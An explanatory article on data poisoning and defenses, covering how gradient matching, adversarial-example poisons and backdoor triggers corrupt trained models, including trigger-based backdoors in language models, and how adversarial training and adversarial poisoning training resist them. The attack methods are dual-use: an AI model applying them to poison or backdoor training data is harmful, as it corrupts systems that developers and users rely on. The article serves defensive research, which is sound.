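# Adversarial training and robust loss functions as defenses against data poisoning

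## How does poisoned data change a model, and what can the training objective do about it?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a training set so that a machine-learning model trained on it fails in a way the attacker chose. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the inputs of a finished model. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Training on data from the open web has since given attackers more opportunities. *SAGE* (2026), a work on cleaning poisoned datasets, reports that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the collection indexes.

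Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, distinguish defenses that remove suspicious examples before training, defenses that weaken the poison's effect during training, and defenses that inspect or repair the finished model. Changing the training objective is a defense of the second kind. The defender leaves the poison in the data and tries to make it harmless during training.

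### Training as an average

A classifier is a function F with a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Each training example consists of an input x and a label y, and a loss function ℓ measures how badly the model's output fits the label. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all N examples small:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

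Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to every class, and the loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the example's label and log is the natural logarithm. For a photograph labeled "dog", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "dog" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives 1%. Language models train on the same loss, with the next word or word fragment as the label.

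The gradient ∇L is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves a short distance α the other way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each example in the batch contributes its own gradient to the parameter update. Poisoned examples affect the model only through these gradients, and the attacker does not change θ directly. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it, so the clean data do not outweigh the poison indefinitely. A model can learn a rare pattern from a few examples if nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

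### Kinds of attack

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. Early ones targeted spam filters. NIST describes attackers who filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail too. Deep networks proved much harder to degrade. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) cut a network's test accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

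A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input without modifying that input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. The attacker tampers with a few training images so that the scanner passes one particular bag as safe. The scanner handles every other bag normally, and routine testing does not reveal the attack.

A backdoor attack makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output when its input contains a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models on data that included documents in which a trigger string preceded random gibberish. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then produced gibberish. The attacker needs some control over the model's inputs during use as well as over its training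 data, but does not need to know in advance which inputs will matter.

Poisoning attacks also differ, whatever their aim, in whether they change the training labels. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. Anyone who looks at such an image can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poison keeps a label that looks right and alters only the input, usually by very little. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) describes pictures of cats, still labelled as cats, with faint alterations that lead a classifier to mistake one specific dog for a cat. Some attackers have to use clean-label poison because they don't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit files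 to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels.

*Checkerboard* (2026) points out that a trigger on a correctly labelled image has to compete with the real features of the class. Those features already let the model get the label right, so clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned data than backdoors that use wrong labels.

### Measuring an attack

The poison fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input. For images, it usually means the largest change to a pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, so ε = 8 allows changes of about 3% of that range. (Some papers use the same letter for the poison fraction.) The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or for backdoors the share of triggered inputs, on which the model gives the output the attacker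 wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test data. An availability attack lowers clean accuracy, while targeted and backdoor attackers try to preserve it. Evaluations of defenses against targeted and backdoor attacks have to report both attack success rate and clean accuracy, because a defense can also prevent a backdoor by stopping the model from learning anything.

The fraction of training data that is poisoned can be a misleading measure of risk, because the same number of poisoned documents can be enough even when there is much more clean data. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200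 at every model size, while no attack succeeded with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

### The attacker's two-level problem

A targeted attacker picks a target input x^t and a false label y^adv, and may add a perturbation Δ_i to each of P training images. The attacker's loss depends on a model that someone else will train later, so one optimisation problem sits inside another:

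$$\min_{\Delta} \; \ell\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\, y^{adv}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

No perturbation may exceed ε, and Δ_i is zero for every image outside the attacker's P. The victim trains normally on the data it receives (right), and the attacker measures how close the resulting model comes to giving the target its false label (left). *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a paper on language-model backdoors, calls this two-level formulation classical, and current attacks still build on it.

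Finding the most effective poison exactly is impractical for deep networks. The attacker must train a network to test each set of perturbations, and improving the set requires the derivative of the final outcome with respect to the poisoned pixels, computed back through every training step. Standard software computes derivatives by storing the intermediate results of each operation, which, as Engstrom and colleagues note, would take terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, differentiated through only a couple of training steps at a time, but it averaged over 24 models. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it required roughly 8,900 epochs, or full passes through the training data, for CIFAR-10. The attacker also does not know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of the training examples, so an exact solution for one training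 run might not suit the next.

Engstrom and colleagues reduced the storage needed by saving only some of the training states and rerunning short stretches of training to recover the others. Storage then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method gives exact derivatives for models with billions of parameters, and the team used it to produce the 14-point drop on CIFAR-10. However, it works well only if the training procedure is unusually smooth, which an attacker cannot arrange. When the team trained a standard network on the same poisoned data, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

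### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues avoid the inner problem altogether. If the attacker could put the target image into the training set under its false label, ordinary training would teach the model that label, because every step would lower the loss on that pair. The attacker can't do that, but can use other, correctly labelled images to move the parameters in much the same direction.

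1. The attacker takes a surrogate, a network that has already learned from clean data, and freezes its parameters θ. In the basic setting it has the same architecture as the victim's model.
2. On this surrogate the attacker computes the target gradient, ∇ℓ(F(x^t, θ), y^adv). This is the gradient that training on the mislabelled target would have supplied.
3. The attacker selects P training images that really do belong to the class y^adv and gives each a random perturbation within ε.
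4. The attacker adds up the gradients of these images, computed with their true labels, and compares the sum with the target gradient:

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{target},\, g_{poison}\rangle}{\lVert g_{target}\rVert \, \lVert g_{poison}\rVert}$$

5. The attacker adjusts the pixels to lower 𝓑, cuts any change larger than ε back to the limit, and repeats this 250 times. Eight random restarts give eight candidate sets, and the attacker keeps the one with the lowest 𝓑.

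The fraction in the formula is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so 𝓑 is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. 𝓑 does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which vary enormously during training. Matching both length and direction at every stage would be hopeless. The attacker never changes the labels, and the victim trains a new network from scratch on the poisoned data.

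Why should this work? For a small step along a training gradient g, the attacker's loss changes as

$$L_{adv}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{adv}(\theta) - \alpha\,\langle \nabla L_{adv}(\theta),\, g\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive, and the victim lowers the attacker's loss while trying only to lower the training loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if this alignment persists and the steps are small enough, training settles at a stationary point of the attacker's loss. The proof assumes that alignment persists, but the attacker enforces it at only one θ, while the victim starts elsewhere and passes through thousands of other values. In experiments with a ResNet-18, a common image network, alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase on clean data.

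The original results, from 2020, were these:

| Dataset and victim model | Poison fraction | ε | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, MobileNet-V2 | 1% | 8 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, VGG11 | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |
| ImageNet, Google's Cloud AutoML | 0.1% | 32 | 1 run in 5 |

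MetaPoison reached 42.5% against the ResNet-18 at ε = 16. Older attacks, which move poison towards the target in the network's internal representation, stayed below 4%. In the ImageNet attack, which drew the most notice, the attacker altered several hundred of more than a million training images. Making the poison took under four GPU-hours, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days. The 80% result rests on only about ten targets, with one retrained network each. The figure for VGG11 was low because the attacker had built the poison on a ResNet-18, which has a different architecture. Building it on a mixed group of six networks raised the figure to 35%.

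An average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 gradient matching attacks against CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, poisoning 1% of the training data and retraining eight networks for each attack. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. A defense that lowers the average may protect only the inputs that were already hard to attack.

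*Winter Soldier* (2025) extends the idea from images to the pretraining of language models. It uses token sequences whose gradient resembles that of a secret prompt and response, so the pair itself never has to appear in the training data.

### Where an objective can intervene

A defender can change several parts of the average-loss formula. Adversarial training replaces each input x_i with the version, within some budget, that raises the loss most, in the hope that a model which must fit a whole neighbourhood of each image will rely less on an attacker's faint pattern. A defender can also generate poison during training and teach the model to resist it. Other defenses change the weight 1/N, which counts every example equally. A trimmed loss, which NIST lists among robust training methods, sets that weight to zero for the examples with the highest loss, and noise-robust losses reduce the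 influence of improbable labels more gradually. Both depend on poison having an unusually high loss, which clean-label poison often does not have. A defender can also limit fitting itself, by restricting how far θ can move or how closely the model can match individual examples. Geiping and colleagues tried this with differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise. It reduced the success of their attack to below 15% only when it also lowered validation accuracy by over 20%.

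### Why the attacker must know the defense

*Witches' Brew* shows that a measure can look like an effective defense only because the attack doesn't account for it. With 1% poison at ε = 16, a first version of the attack succeeded every time when the victim trained without data augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images during training, which is a routine way to improve accuracy. When the attackers applied the same random crops and flips while making the poison, success rose to 91.25%.

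An attack of this second sort is called an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one that an adversary constructs after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. In the two-level problem, the attacker replaces the victim's ordinary training on the right-hand side with the defended training and optimises again. Researchers began testing this way in work on evasion, where the lack of such tests had done a lot of damage. The 2018 paper circumvented seven of nine defenses from a single conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more, all of whose designers had attempted adaptive tests.

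Research on poisoning has been slower to test defenses against attackers who know how they work. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025 and found that their designers almost never ran such tests, and seldom tested against clean-label poison. More than 73% of the evaluations used CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST. When researchers do test against informed attackers, the results tend to change. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a filter for text-summarisation data caught 90.4% of the poison, but only 73.8% once the attacker spread the poison evenly over the range of influence scores that the filter relied on. A separate check on the trained models still flagged every poisoned one.

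A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the attacker's optimiser may have missed an attack that would work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in 8 of 24 comparisons, and the suspected cause is that some defended models gave the optimiser a poor signal. This problem is more likely with poisoning than with most attacks, because the optimiser has to work through an entire training run. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier availability attack had lowered accuracy by less than one point under the conditions that Engstrom and colleagues used, and undefended training looked robust until they found a better way to compute the gradient.

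## Does ordinary adversarial training protect against poisoned data?

Adversarial training began as a defense against evasion. An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels very slightly, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Training on such examples also protects a model fairly well against availability attacks if the defender allows for changes as large as the attacker's, but it makes the model less accurate even when there is no attack. Adversarial training sometimes defeats backdoor attacks and sometimes strengthens them.

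### The objective

With a defense budget of ε_d, the average loss becomes an average of worst-case losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon_d} \ell\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

This average is the model's adversarial risk, while the ordinary average loss is its natural risk. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the defender approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

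1. The defender starts from a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. The defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the parameters, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel has now changed by more than ε_d, the defender cuts the change back to the limit.
4. After several repetitions, the defender updates θ as usual, using the gradient at the perturbed image and its original label.

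*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng et al., 2021) used seven such steps of size ε_d/5, so each parameter update needed eight gradient computations instead of one.

### A bound on the damage

Tao and colleagues study clean-label availability attacks in which the attacker may change every training image by up to ε. They argue that, because distance is symmetric, the original image also lies within ε of its poisoned copy. A defender who trains on every image within ε of the poisoned copy therefore also trains on the original, without knowing which image it is.

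The proof takes a few lines. Write the poisoned image as x̂_i = x_i + Δ_i, with ‖Δ_i‖ ≤ ε ≤ ε_d. The perturbation −Δ_i is then one of those over which the defender maximises, and adding it to x̂_i gives back x_i. The maximum can't be smaller than the loss at that one point, so for any parameters θ

$$\ell\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_d} \ell\big(F(\hat{x}_i+\delta,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

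Averaging over all examples gives

$$\text{natural risk on the clean data} \;\le\; \text{adversarial risk on the poisoned data}$$

The published theorem covers whole distributions of data instead of a finite training set, but uses the same step.

The bound holds however the attacker chose the perturbations, even if the attacker knows the defense. But it applies only to an average, and a targeted attacker who causes one error among 10,000 test images changes average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. It also doesn't cover inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. (*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to such attacks by having the defender train against poison that the defender generates.) The bound fails if ε_d is smaller than ε, and defenders seldom know ε. Since PGD only approximates the maximum, the loss that a defender measures may be lower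 than the true bound. The bound is also useful only if training can make the adversarial risk small.

### How much accuracy returns

Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which altered every training image. Attacker and defender both had a budget of 8, and the victim was a ResNet-18. The figures are clean accuracy in percent, from a single run each:

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
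|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| Perturbations from a specially trained generator | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Each image pushed further into its own class | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| One pattern per class, suggesting a wrong class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| One pattern per class, suggesting the right class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
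| One random pattern per class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Adversarial training brought accuracy back to within about 2.5 points of what it achieves on clean data. Random noise of the same size helped little, so the defender does need to search for the worst perturbation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy by more than nine points when there is no attacker (top row).

The random patterns work against ordinary training even though they are unrelated to what the pictures show and took about six seconds to make, compared with about five days for the generator. Each pattern predicts its class perfectly on the poisoned data, so the model relies on it almost exclusively. Adversarial training prevents this because the defender's perturbations are large enough to erase the pattern.

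A simple model explains the effect. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1, and that feature j of an image has the average value yμ_j plus Gaussian noise. One feature is strong, with μ = 1, and a great many are weak, with μ equal to some small number η. The best ordinary linear classifier weights each feature in proportion to μ_j. Under adversarial training, the best weights are proportional to

$$w_j = \mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max\big(|\mu_j| - \varepsilon_d,\; 0\big)$$

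The defender in effect subtracts its budget, ε_d, from every feature and ignores features smaller than ε_d. An attacker with ε = 2η can shift the weak features from η to −η, so that ordinary training learns the wrong sign for them. If there are enough weak features, they outweigh the strong feature on clean data. Adversarial training with ε_d = 2η gives them no weight. If the attacker instead exaggerates the weak features from η to 3η, adversarial training subtracts 2η, which restores their original value of η.

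A defense budget smaller than the attacker's often works better than the equal budget suggested by the theorem. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the attacker's changes could have a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. The best defense budget was about 0.4 for the two attacks that give a whole class one optimised pattern, and about 0.25 for those that treat each image separately. A budget of about 0.1 was enough to weaken the random patterns.

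### Adversarial examples as poison

Pushing each image towards a wrong class turns the training set into a collection of adversarial examples. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, showed how damaging this can be. Their attacker avoids the two-level problem by training a network on clean data, freezing its parameters θ*, and solving

$$\max_{\Delta} \; \sum_i \ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta^*),\, y_i\big)$$

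with 250 steps of PGD. The images keep their original labels, and the victim trains a new network on them from scratch. At ε = 8, this cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. In another version, the attacker chooses one wrong class for each class and pushes all of its images there. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the simpler one left it at 36.63%.

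Adversarial training also trains the model on adversarial examples, but it protects the model because the defender recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, leaving no fixed pattern to learn. A poisoning attacker's perturbations stay the same in every epoch, and the victim model fits them exactly.

Fowl and colleagues argue that this poison works much like wrong labels. A perturbation that makes a network see a cat in a picture of a dog contains features that really do help to identify cats, though people can't see them. The victim learns these features under the label "dog" and later takes real cats for dogs. Three observations support this explanation:

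- The victim reached 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned training images but only 6.16% on the unaltered originals of the same images.
- When the attacker had pushed dogs towards cats, the victim called clean cats dogs, and the other pairs of classes followed the same pattern.
- When the researchers relabelled each poisoned image with the wrong class that the attacker's network saw in it, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

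Victims can't defend themselves by relabelling the data, because they would need the attacker's network to do it. Adversarial training doesn't require that network, and it restored accuracy to 83.01% on the version of the poisoned data that pairs each class with a single wrong class. Differentially private training reached 24.61%, and none of five kinds of data augmentation exceeded 15.86%.

These attacks do less damage when some of the data are clean. When one image in ten was unaltered, ordinary training reached 85.34% accuracy, about what adversarial training achieves on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. When half were unaltered, it reached 92.20%, against 92.48% for training on the clean half alone. The poison then does little more than make the altered images useless for training, and adversarial training would reduce accuracy more than the attack does. Adversarial training reduces accuracy more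 on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training on clean data.

It makes more sense to assume that an attacker controls the entire dataset when the "attacker" owns it. For example, a social media company might alter its users' photographs before publishing them so that nobody else can train on them. Researchers call such data unlearnable. Adversarial training is the obstacle to this kind of protection, and several of the attacks against it come from research on unlearnable data.

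### Poison made to survive adversarial training

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) attributed the failure of earlier poison to the networks that attackers used to make it. An ordinarily trained network relies heavily on weak features, so poison made with it consists of features that adversarial training discards. The paper's attack, ADVIN, differs in three ways. First, the attacker trains the network adversarially, so that the perturbations contain features that survive adversarial training. Second, the attack moves all images of a class towards the same wrong class, because choosing the wrong class at random or separately for each image had little effect. Third, the attacker's network starts from random parameters and learns alongside the poison, which resembles the victim's training more closely than using a finished network would.

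On CIFAR-10, ADVIN reduced the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 85.14% to 56.52%. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on test images that an evasion attacker has perturbed by up to 8, fell from 51.71% to 0.57%. The victim would have had no warning, since robust accuracy on the poisoned training set exceeded 95%, compared with about 70% when training on clean data.

However, the poison had a budget of 32 and the defense a budget of 8, so the bound did not apply. A defense budget of 16 removed most of the damage to clean accuracy, which was 67.36% with poison and 67.94% without. The bound does apply at a matching budget of 32, but clean accuracy was then only 32.53% with poison and 34.50% without. An attacker who can use large perturbations can therefore succeed without defeating adversarial training, if the budget needed for protection lowers accuracy too much. As with Fowl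 and colleagues' attack, a little clean data helps a lot. When the attacker poisoned 80% of the images, clean accuracy was 80.57%, compared with 73.98% from training on the clean 20% alone.

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues kept both budgets at 8 and attacked robustness to evasion instead of clean accuracy. Their attacker lowers the loss on each training image by strengthening weak features that already point to the correct class. In the linear model above, a weak feature grows from η to η + ε. Adversarial training subtracts ε, which leaves η, so the defender ends up with the ordinary classifier and none of the robustness. For real images, the poison worked best when the attacker made it with a slightly robust network, adversarially trained with a budget of 2.

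Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose under this attack, from 82.17% to 88.07%, which is consistent with the 2021 bound. But accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard battery of evasion attacks, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would have mistaken the poisoned data for an improvement. Doubling the defense budget is enough to restore a guarantee, because any input within ε of an original image lies within 2ε of the poisoned copy and is therefore covered by the training. In practice a budget of 14 worked best, with 48.63% accuracy against AutoAttack and 80.00% clean accuracy.

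### Entangled features

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that lowers clean accuracy without exceeding the defender's budget. With the attack and defense budgets both set to 8, it reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by 13.31 points, about seven times the effect of earlier attacks. The loss was as large as if the defender had discarded 83% of the training data. The paper also reports that the attack works against larger defense budgets and when only part of the data is poisoned.

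The attacker's aim is to make images of different classes share features, so that a model has trouble telling the classes apart. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. Let g(x) be the internal representation of an image in a reference network, which has itself undergone adversarial training, and let μ_y be the average representation of class y. The attacker either pushes each image away from the centre of its own class or pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class, y′:

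$$\text{push:}\;\; \max_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \lVert g(x_i+\Delta_i)-\mu_{y_i}\rVert \qquad\quad \text{pull:}\;\; \min_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \lVert g(x_i+\Delta_i)-\mu_{y'_i}\rVert$$

The theorem still holds. Natural risk on the clean data can't exceed adversarial risk on the poisoned data, but the attacker has made it impossible to bring that adversarial risk down.

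As a one-dimensional example, suppose that all cats lie at −1.5 and all dogs at +1.5, and that the poisoning and adversarial training budgets are both 1. On clean data, adversarial training has to label everything from −2.5 to −0.5 "cat" and everything from 0.5 to 2.5 "dog", which is easy. If the attacker moves every image one unit towards the middle, to −0.5 and +0.5, the ranges become −1.5 to 0.5 for cats and −0.5 to 1.5 for dogs. These overlap, so a classifier that draws a single dividing line can be safe for at most one class, and its adversarial error is at least 50%.

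A classifier that labels everything a cat reaches that minimum but is wrong about half of the clean data. One that puts the dividing line at 1 also reaches it and makes no mistakes on clean data. The bound holds for both, but the training objective doesn't favour the better one. The neighbourhoods still contain the originals, as the proof requires, but they also contain many points that the model can't classify consistently.

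When the budgets match, the adversarial loss on the training set stays high, so the defender can see that something is wrong. This sign is ambiguous, though, because the adversarially trained networks of Wang and colleagues misclassified about 30% of the perturbed training set even when the original CIFAR-10 images were unpoisoned.

### Backdoors

The bound doesn't help against backdoors, because the attacker also adds the trigger to the test input, often changing it by far more than ε_d. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that adversarial training made networks easier to backdoor, and increasingly so as they became more robust to adversarial examples. They saw the same effect when they improved robustness by penalizing large input gradients. As they increased the penalty, the attack success rate rose from 45.3% to 99.3%.

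The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, preferred the narrower description that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones and are therefore more likely to pick up a trigger that always appears with the same class. The linear model is consistent with this description. A small checkerboard in the corner of an image changes a few pixels by a large amount, so subtracting a budget of 8 hardly weakens it. The same subtraction removes many of the faint natural features that would otherwise compete with the trigger.

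Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* and showed that it depends on the kind of perturbation. They put a checkerboard of 3 × 3 pixels on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, with a poison fraction of 0.5%. As the defense budget for pixel changes grew to 12, the attack success rate rose to 100%. At 16 it dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was then only about 70%. They then tried spatial adversarial training, whose inner loop moves pixels instead of changing their values. This lowered the success rate to 3.03% at a clean accuracy of 84.21%, probably because small distortions break up the checkerboard. Random distortions that reduced accuracy about as much left the success rate at 44.98%.

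Against triggers that cover the whole image, adversarial training with pixel changes works better than spatial adversarial training. When the attacker blended a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the poisoned images, training with pixel changes of up to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial adversarial training did not remove the backdoor. Weng and colleagues had mainly studied small patch triggers and training with pixel changes, the combination in which adversarial training does the most harm. The trade-off they found is real, but it does not apply to adversarial training in general.

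An experiment by Tao and colleagues in 2021 supports this reading. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Networks learned the digit and ignored the photograph, much as they would learn a trigger. Adversarial training with the same budget for every pixel did not help, and a VGG-16 network scored 51.6%, about chance, once the digits were random. The score was 91.2% when the defender instead let the digit vary freely and held the photograph fixed, but this required knowing which half of the image to distrust.

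Since a defender does not usually know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined spatial distortions and pixel changes during training. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished model, kept accuracy at 88.20% with an attack success rate of 7.77%, but it requires clean data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the combined training lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues add that the combined training weakens but no longer eliminates checkerboard backdoors when the attacker controls 5% or 10% of the data.

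A more recent attack casts doubt on the idea that whole-image triggers are easier to defend against. Grond, a backdoor attack described in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, which is exactly the kind of change adversarial training is meant to neutralise. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures, adversarial training made the models much more robust to ordinary evasion attacks but did not lower Grond's success rate.

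## Can a model be trained against poisons it makes for itself?

Ordinary adversarial training is designed for a different attack from targeted poisoning. The defender alters an image so that the model misclassifies that same image, whereas a poisoner alters some images so that the model later misclassifies a different one. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) introduces adversarial poisoning training, in which the defender simulates the poisoner. In every training batch, the defender turns some images into poison aimed at the others, then trains the model to label all of them correctly. Several of the paper's authors had also worked on *Witches' Brew*, which introduced gradient matching, the strongest poisoning attack of the time. In their experiments, adversarial poisoning training reduced that attack's success rate from 90% to zero. The defense lowers accuracy somewhat and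 requires a great deal of computing, and nobody outside the original team appears to have tested it against poison designed to defeat it.

### From the attack to an objective

A defender who knew the target could reverse the attacker's two-level problem and look for parameters that still give the target its true label under the strongest poisoning the attacker's budget allows. But the defender doesn't know the target, the false label, or which training images are poisoned.

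The defender therefore uses random training images as stand-ins. One image, x_p, plays the part of a poisoned image, and another, x_t, plays the target. Any labelled image can serve as a target, since the defender already has its correct label and can teach the model the right answer. The objective averages over random pairs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_p,y_p),\,(x_t,y_t)} \Big[ \ell\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),\,y_p\big) + \ell\big(F(x_t+\Delta_t,\theta),\,y_t\big) \Big]$$

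$$\text{where} \quad (\Delta_p,\Delta_t) \in \arg\min \; L_{adv}(x_p+\Delta_p,\; x_t+\Delta_t,\; \theta)$$

L_adv is the objective of whichever attack the defender simulates, and the perturbations must stay within that attack's limits. In gradient matching, the attacker can't modify the target, so Δ_t is zero. L_adv is 𝓑, the mismatch between the poison's gradient and the target's gradient under its false label.

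The second line is much easier to solve than the real attacker's problem. The simulated attacker makes poison against the current parameters θ, so the defender never has to train one network inside the training of another. The defender makes new poison as θ changes.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case where L_adv is minus the sum of the two losses, so minimising it means finding the perturbation that raises each image's own loss the most. With any other L_adv, the bound that protects average accuracy no longer applies. The bound depends on training at the highest loss within the budget, and an image perturbed to match another image's gradient may not have a high loss. The objective also guarantees nothing about a particular target, because it averages over random targets, while a real attacker chooses one.

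### One batch

For gradient matching, a single training step goes as follows.

1. The defender takes a batch and puts each image into the poison group with probability s, and otherwise into the target group. With 128 images and s = 0.75, about 96 become poison and 32 become targets.
2. The defender gives the targets a false label. Real attackers usually take their poison from the class they want the target to be mistaken for, so the defender picks whichever class is most common in the poison group.
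3. The defender runs a short attack on the current model, adjusting the pixels of the poison group for five steps.
4. The defender throws the false labels away, puts the two groups back together and updates θ on the whole batch with its true labels.

The defender redraws the groups for the next batch, so an image that was poison in one epoch may be a target in the next.

The simulated attack is cruder than the real one, since the defender takes only five steps while the attacker in *Witches' Brew* takes 2,000 in all. But the defender can poison three quarters of a batch, while the attacker typically controls 1% of the data, and the defender has to match gradients only at the current θ, not throughout a training run.

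Even five steps are slow because 𝓑 is itself made of gradients with respect to the parameters, and the defender must differentiate it again with respect to the pixels. This second differentiation takes longer than an ordinary training step, and the defender must do it five times per batch.

A case with two classes shows what the update does. Let p be the probability that the model gives the target's true class, and let m = log(p/(1−p)) be the log-odds in that class's favour. The gradients of the target's loss under its true and false labels are

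$$\nabla(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla m \qquad\qquad \nabla\big(-\log(1-p)\big) = p\,\nabla m$$

They point in exactly opposite directions. Poison that matches the second one lowers m when the model trains on it, while the correctly labelled target raises m. Since both are in the same batch, the model can reduce its total loss only by fitting the poison without moving the targets across the boundary.

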